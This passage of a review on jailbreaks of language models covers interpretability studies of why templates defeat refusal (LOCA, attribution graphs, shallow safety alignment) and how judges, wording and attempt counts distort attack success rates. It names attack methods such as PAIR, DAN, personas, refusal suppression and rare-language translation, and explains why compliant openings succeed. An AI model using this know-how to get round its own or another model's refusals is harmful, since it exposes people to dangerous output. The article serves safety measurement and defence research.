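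The explanation from an early layer is less convincing. Restoring refusal there took five changes, the last of which strengthened a direction that responds to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misread this direction. Another change was to a direction activated by texts with no clear pattern, yet they interpreted the change as evidence that the model treated making up information as harmless. The explanation depends on these interpretations being correct, although the edits restored refusal either way.

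Another reason for doubt is that LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja paired the tokens of the two prompts at random. If LOCA were restoring what the template had changed at particular words, random pairing should have made it less effective. They suggest that most tokens of a refused request carry a similar safety signal, so almost any of them can supply it. In that case, LOCA finds an efficient way to bring refusal back, but it may not be reversing what the template did.

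LOCA also counts a refusal as restored when the answer and the original refusal start with the same token. In about 10 percent of Llama's successful jailbreaks, the first tokens matched before LOCA changed anything. One such answer began with the Roman numeral "I", and the refusal began with "I cannot". In another, the model declined in its first sentences and then gave a second, harmful answer, as the template had asked. When Kumar and Ahuja judged complete answers for 50 Llama prompts, LOCA still did better than the earlier methods.

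### An active feature need not be a cause

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues found the opposite in their July 2026 study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They built attribution graphs for 30 attacks on Llama-2-7B and for a harmless prompt paired with each attack. An attribution graph represents a model's processing of one prompt as a network of features, with arrows for the estimated influence of one feature on another.

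Only four attacks succeeded. For each, Wagle and colleagues found the three features whose activity had increased most compared with the harmless prompt and set them to zero. The model still did not refuse in any of the four cases. With so few cases, the intervention could still work up to about half the time, but there are good reasons to expect this kind of intervention to fail.

The effect of switching off feature $k$ on an output $y$ is approximately

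$$\Delta y \approx -a_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k},$$

where $a_k$ is the feature's activity. A feature with activity 10 and an influence of 0.01 per unit changes the output by 0.1. One with activity 1 and an influence of 0.5 changes it by 0.5, five times as much. Wagle and colleagues chose features by the growth in their activity alone. LOCA's formula multiplies the change in a state by its influence, which is probably one reason why it found effective edits.

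The paired prompts made the choice even harder. One prompt asked about cooking techniques, while the attack paired with it moved from cooking to chemistry to explosives. The features that became active may simply represent explosives. In the bakery example, a feature for ginger would be much more active in a request for the gingerbread recipe than in a question about the weather, but switching it off would not restore the bakery's rule. LOCA avoids most of this problem by comparing a jailbreak with the same request in plain form.

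Switching off the chosen features can fail even if they matter, because other features may have the same effect. The three features accounted for only about 15 percent of the newly active total, and Wagle and colleagues report preliminary signs that related features became more active after the edit. Switching off new features also cannot restore a refusal signal that the attack has suppressed, whereas LOCA could strengthen directions as well as weaken them.

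Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks reroute computation. The change in influence along paths through the graph correlated with success at 0.46, while the number of suppressed or newly active features did not correlate significantly. The correlation depends on the same four successes, three from prompts that drift from a harmless topic to a harmful one and one from a prompt with a similar structure. The 15 prompts with personas, special modes, hypothetical framing or orders to ignore instructions all failed, so the study provides almost no evidence about how these components work. The researchers also tried 500 more pairs, but the topics in each pair were so different that the graphs shared no paths to compare.

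Even if a jailbreak does reroute the model's computation, that would not favour either hypothesis, because the cause could be a strong instruction or a kind of prompt that safety training did not cover.

### Shallow safety alignment

Qi and colleagues (2024) proposed that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, which they called shallow safety alignment. A model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

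$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If a harmful answer begins with "Sure" and training lowers the probability of that word from 90 percent to 0.1 percent, the whole answer becomes 900 times less likely, even if every later token is as probable as before. Training can therefore make harmful answers rare without teaching the model to stop once it has begun one. In that case, a template that gets the model to produce the first few words will probably get the rest of the answer too.

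This idea most directly explains why a compliant opening works. It also fits refusal suppression and rigid output formats, which leave less room for the usual first words of a refusal. A persona or scene may also change how an answer begins, but the idea doesn't imply that it must.

*HARC* found that after DAN and PAIR had succeeded, the model's internal harm and refusal signals became strong while it was writing its answer, too late to stop it from complying. CodeAttack produced only moderate signals, so its success depended less on timing. LOCA's results are also consistent with shallow alignment, because changes aimed only at the first token often restored refusal. However, the developer-mode answer declined first and complied afterwards, so the first words do not always determine whether the model complies.

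Shallow alignment fits both hypotheses equally well, for the same reasons that the success of the compliant opening does. The late refusal signal in *HARC* is slight evidence against mismatched generalization, because the signal did generalize to the middle of an answer. But the model may never have learned to act on it there.

### Why the activations do not settle the dispute

The two hypotheses are hard to separate because refusal depends on the difference between two tendencies. Let $r$ be the strength of the model's tendency to refuse a request and $c$ the strength of its tendency to comply, and suppose that it refuses when $r - c$ is positive. In their simplest versions, competing objectives says that a template raises $c$, and mismatched generalization says that it lowers $r$. Both changes lower $r - c$, which alone determines whether the model refuses.

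A single refusal direction may also measure only the difference between a model's tendency to refuse and its tendency to help. Ball and colleagues built a helpfulness direction for Vicuna 13B to see whether jailbreaks strengthen the tendency to help. Helpfulness moved in the opposite direction to harm and refusal, so they could not tell whether the tendency to help had grown or the tendency to refuse had weakened.

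Comparing harmful and harmless requests inside the same template can show whether the template does more than add a constant pull towards compliance. If it added the same amount to $c$ for both, subtracting one state from the other would cancel that amount, and the contrast would keep its strength. Chowdhury and colleagues made this comparison and found that the contrast shrank at the start of the answer, so the templates must have done more than add a constant in their models. The templates could have failed to trigger the refusal signal, as mismatched generalization implies, or their instructions could have actively suppressed it, which would be a more complex form of competing objectives.

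A direct test would vary the template's demand and its form separately. One set of templates would keep the same form but demand compliance more or less firmly. If firmer demands weakened the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, that would support competing objectives. Another set would make the same demand in forms that are more or less common in the model's safety training, which is possible with open models whose training data are public. If rarer forms weakened the contrast, that would favour mismatched generalization.

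## How the choice of judge, wording and number of attempts changes the result

Any one of three choices can make the same template component look powerful or useless: which wordings the researchers try, how many attempts they allow, and who or what judges the answers.

### Three templates and the requests they cover

PAIR uses a second model to write prompts and revise them in response to the target's answers. That model's instructions come in three versions: role-play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested each version on 100 HarmBench requests. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each version succeeded with three rounds of revision.

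| Instructions | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 53 | 61 |
| Logical appeal | 55 | 64 |
| Authority | 69 | 75 |
| At least one of the three | 88 | 93 |

On Mistral-7B, the other two versions succeeded on 19 requests that the authority version missed. The average of the three, 59 percent, does not show how much each contributes. Dropping the authority version could lose between 0 and 33 of the 88 requests, and dropping role-play could lose up to 19. Calculating the exact losses would require knowing which requests each version succeeded on.

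Some of the gain may come from having three tries. Maple and colleagues did not run any one version three times for comparison. If the three versions succeeded independently on Mistral-7B, at least one would work on $1 - 0.47 \times 0.45 \times 0.31 = 93$ percent of requests. The actual figure is slightly lower, so there is no sign in these rates that each version specialises in requests that the others miss. However, some requests are harder than others, which also lowers the figure and could hide some specialisation.

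Maple and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate of every variant, the share of requests on which at least one variant works, and the gap between the best variant and the average. Their other experiment shows why the individual variants matter. They tested 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a cipher through examples. On Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded on 81 percent of requests and the average version on 16 percent. But the best version leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it contains no cipher, and the same is true of the best versions on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B. The cipher generally made the attack less effective on these small models, so reporting 81 percent as the success rate of a cipher attack would wrongly attribute that success to the cipher.

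### More attempts, larger or smaller effects

Researchers often try a request several times and count it as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

The number of attempts can change which requests a component seems to help with most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a component raises the success rate per attempt from 1 to 3 percent on hard requests and from 20 to 40 percent on easier ones. With one attempt, the gain is larger on the easier requests. With 50 independent attempts, the component adds 39 points on the hard requests and almost nothing on the easier ones, because those nearly always succeed without it.

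A template that gets many attempts should be compared with a bare request that gets just as many. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with output randomness set high. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer was judged a success. The benchmark that supplied the requests had reported success rates of 31 percent for a single attempt and 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreaks, which used about 50 attempts. The judges were different, so the 83 and 88 percent are only roughly comparable, but repetition could explain much of the jailbreak's apparent effect.

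The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a science-fiction template with a program that rewords requests, using 50 requests to Vicuna-7B. The template succeeded on 32 percent of requests with one answer each, while the program succeeded on 64 percent with up to 25 answers each. When both were allowed up to five answers, the template succeeded on 66 percent and the program on 16 percent. This change also reduced the program from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

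Judging errors accumulate with attempts too. The judge that Timm and colleagues used for their frontier models counted 2.3 percent of failed attempts as successes. At that rate, if errors were independent, a request that produced 50 harmless answers would have a 69 percent chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared judges with 6,642 human labels, found that attacks that sample many answers gained disproportionately from such errors. The human labels covered only answers that one automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the judges' poor accuracy in that study applies to difficult cases rather than to all answers.

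A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. When *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, attack success fell by 12 to 24 points. The attacks still ranked in the same order, although some of the test sets had only ten requests. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from the judge's output. This makes the verdicts repeatable, but they can still be wrong.

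### Answers that neither refuse nor help

An earlier paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic had a 43 percent success rate on GPT-4. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, but most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent. They compared automated judges with people's ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful. A judge that searched for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of 17 jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank less effective jailbreaks higher.

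The StrongREJECT paper introduced a judge that gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by averaging how specific and how convincing it is. The judge overrated answers by only 0.01 on average, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. Later researchers adopted it widely, but it is less accurate on some kinds of answers.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing judges on 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave to 11 jailbreak methods, after excluding answers with common refusal phrases. The paper's accuracy figures imply that people considered only 73 of the answers (22 percent) to be real successes. One benchmark's judge counted about 305 successes, while StrongREJECT's judge found only about a quarter of the real ones. With GPT-5.1 as the judging model, StrongREJECT found none of the real successes, so a more capable model can make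 a strict scoring rule less accurate.

JailMeter splits an answer into segments, keeps those that bear on the original request, and revises the selection for relevance and brevity. It then judges only the remaining text, which leaves out material from the wrapper, such as a story or code. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 97 percent of the answers. The comparison favours JailMeter, however, because Huang and colleagues wrote both the judge and the labelling rule. Their rule requires a complete answer, so partial help counts as a failed attack. Under the three-level scoring in the persuasion experiments, some of the same answers would have counted as partial compliance.

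### When a component changes the judge's errors

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that a judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. As Chouldechova and colleagues explain, the expected measured rate is

$$m = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same with and without a component, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by $t - f$. For Timm and colleagues' judge, $t - f$ is 0.74, so a component that really added 10 points would appear to add 7.4.

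A component that changes $t$ or $f$ is a more serious problem. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of each model's answers. But it makes different errors on each model, so the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. If the two sets of answers instead came from one model, first without and then with a story in the prompt, the story would appear to add 14 percentage points even though it had no effect on the true rate.

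Template components often change the form of an answer, which could change the judge's verdict. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task detected 97 percent of the harmful answers, while three general chat models detected between 6 and 65 percent. Adding harmless framing around the harmful text, which was left unchanged, reversed between 57 and 100 percent of the chat models' verdicts. A single refusal sentence at the start of the answer accounted for much of this effect. Refusal suppression bans such sentences, so it could raise the measured success rate partly by making harmful answers easier for the judge to detect.

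Nguyen and colleagues found that judges can differ widely. The table shows the percentage of 150 cases (50 requests on each of Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) that each judge counted as successful.

| Prompt | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Chat model with StrongREJECT's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Science-fiction template | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |

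The fictional scenario adds 53 points, adds 29, or subtracts 1, depending on the judge. Each fictional prompt had only one answer, so the judges all scored the same answers. Translation had four attempts per request, one in each of four languages. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 translation answers selected for the classifier only translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so they could not determine which judge was most accurate.

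### The jailbreak tax

Even when a jailbroken model addresses the request, its answer may be worse than usual. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, so there were no refusals to overcome. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions wrapped in the same jailbreaks. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce answer quality most.

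The quality of harmful answers is hard to check, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology, either by an instruction in the system message or by fine-tuning. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked whether the answers were right. If $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $A_J$ the accuracy of the answers obtained with a jailbreak, the tax is

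$$\frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}.$$

The 70-billion-parameter Llama originally answered 94 percent of school mathematics questions correctly. PAIR reduced that accuracy by up to 92 percent, leaving fewer than one answer in ten correct. A prompt containing many examples of compliance reduced accuracy only a little but often failed to get an answer. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. Larger models lost no less accuracy than smaller ones.

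One study of Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on the model's own safety training and reworded mathematics problems to involve dangerous objects. Some jailbreaks got answers to more than 99 percent of these problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26 percent compared with similar problems about harmless but unusual things, such as unicorns. Strange subject matter alone therefore does not explain the loss.

Because PAIR can also rewrite the question, some of its wrong answers may be correct answers to a changed question. In mathematics, a single mistake makes the answer wrong, whereas general advice can still be useful with small errors. The jailbreak tax may therefore be different for harmful requests.

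### Two judges, opposite rankings

The harmful compliance rate is the share of answers that do not refuse multiplied by the share of those answers that give the harmful help. A component can therefore reduce refusals and still lower harmful compliance, if it lowers the second share by a larger factor than it raises the first. Encoding the request could have this effect by making the model less likely to refuse it but also less likely to understand it.

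In the bakery example, suppose a customer asks for the secret recipe 100 times in each of three ways. All the numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Refuses | Answers without a usable recipe | Gives a usable recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Encoded request | 20 | 65 | 15 |
| Radio play | 45 | 10 | 45 |

When a judge checks only for refusals, the encoding raises the success rate from 30 to 80 percent and the radio play raises it from 30 to 55. When a judge checks whether the baker could use the recipe, the encoding lowers the rate from 25 to 15 percent and the radio play raises it from 25 to 45. Both judges apply their rules correctly. The persona that Zhang and colleagues optimised shows a similar but milder split, since it removed nearly all of GPT-4o's explicit refusals but barely increased harmful answers.

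### Attacks that help a defender

*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* rates attacks by how much they help a developer. The researchers tested ten kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B. For each kind, they put demonstrations based on that attack in the prompt and measured how well the model then resisted a range of attacks. The table shows three of the ten.

| Attack | ASR without defence (%) | Rank by ASR | Defence score | Rank by defence score |
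|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string | 62 | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Refusal suppression | 27 | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0 | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

Role-play attacks never succeeded against this model, yet their demonstrations were among the most useful. A developer who collected only successful attacks would have left them out. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.22, but with only ten attacks the true value could plausibly be from about −0.5 to 0.7. The defence scores are also close together, so small measurement errors could change their order.

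This test used demonstrations in the prompt rather than training the model, and scored each attack by itself rather than with Shapley values. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* also tested groups of attacks on Ministral-3-8B, with a score that penalised needless refusals. The two attacks with the highest ASR scored 0.57 together, compared with an average of 0.62 for random pairs and 0.85 for the best pair found by search. The top four by ASR scored 0.86, compared with 0.53 for random groups of four and 0.94 for the best group found. ASR was therefore a poor guide to choosing two attacks but a fairly good one to choosing four.

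### What a component study should report

A component study should report the number of refusals, harmful answers and other answers for every version of the prompt, including the bare request. It should use the same number of attempts for every version, report single-attempt results separately, and test several wordings of each component. If the researchers also publish the outcome for each request and wording, others can calculate interactions and see which requests each component affects.

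Studies should also check the requests they use. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten political requests in a well-known benchmark clearly violated the policy it was meant to test. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, which many component studies use, were for bomb-making instructions. Such near-duplicates make a sample look larger than it is, so studies should group them when calculating uncertainty.

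Researchers should also name the judge, publish its instructions and settings, and compare its labels with human ones. The comparison has to cover each version of the prompt separately, because a component can change the judge's errors. They can then estimate the true success rate for each version by solving the earlier equation:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{m-f}{t-f}.$$

When there are too few human labels for this, researchers can at least recalculate the results under unfavourable labels, as Chowdhury and colleagues did, to see which conclusions depend on the judge.

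The labelling is feasible. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the judge's false-success rate from 10 to 20 percent, researchers need about 200 human-labelled failures from each of the two versions they compare. A three-component experiment has eight versions, so it needs about 1,600, a quarter of the number of answers labelled by people for *A Coin Flip for Safety*.
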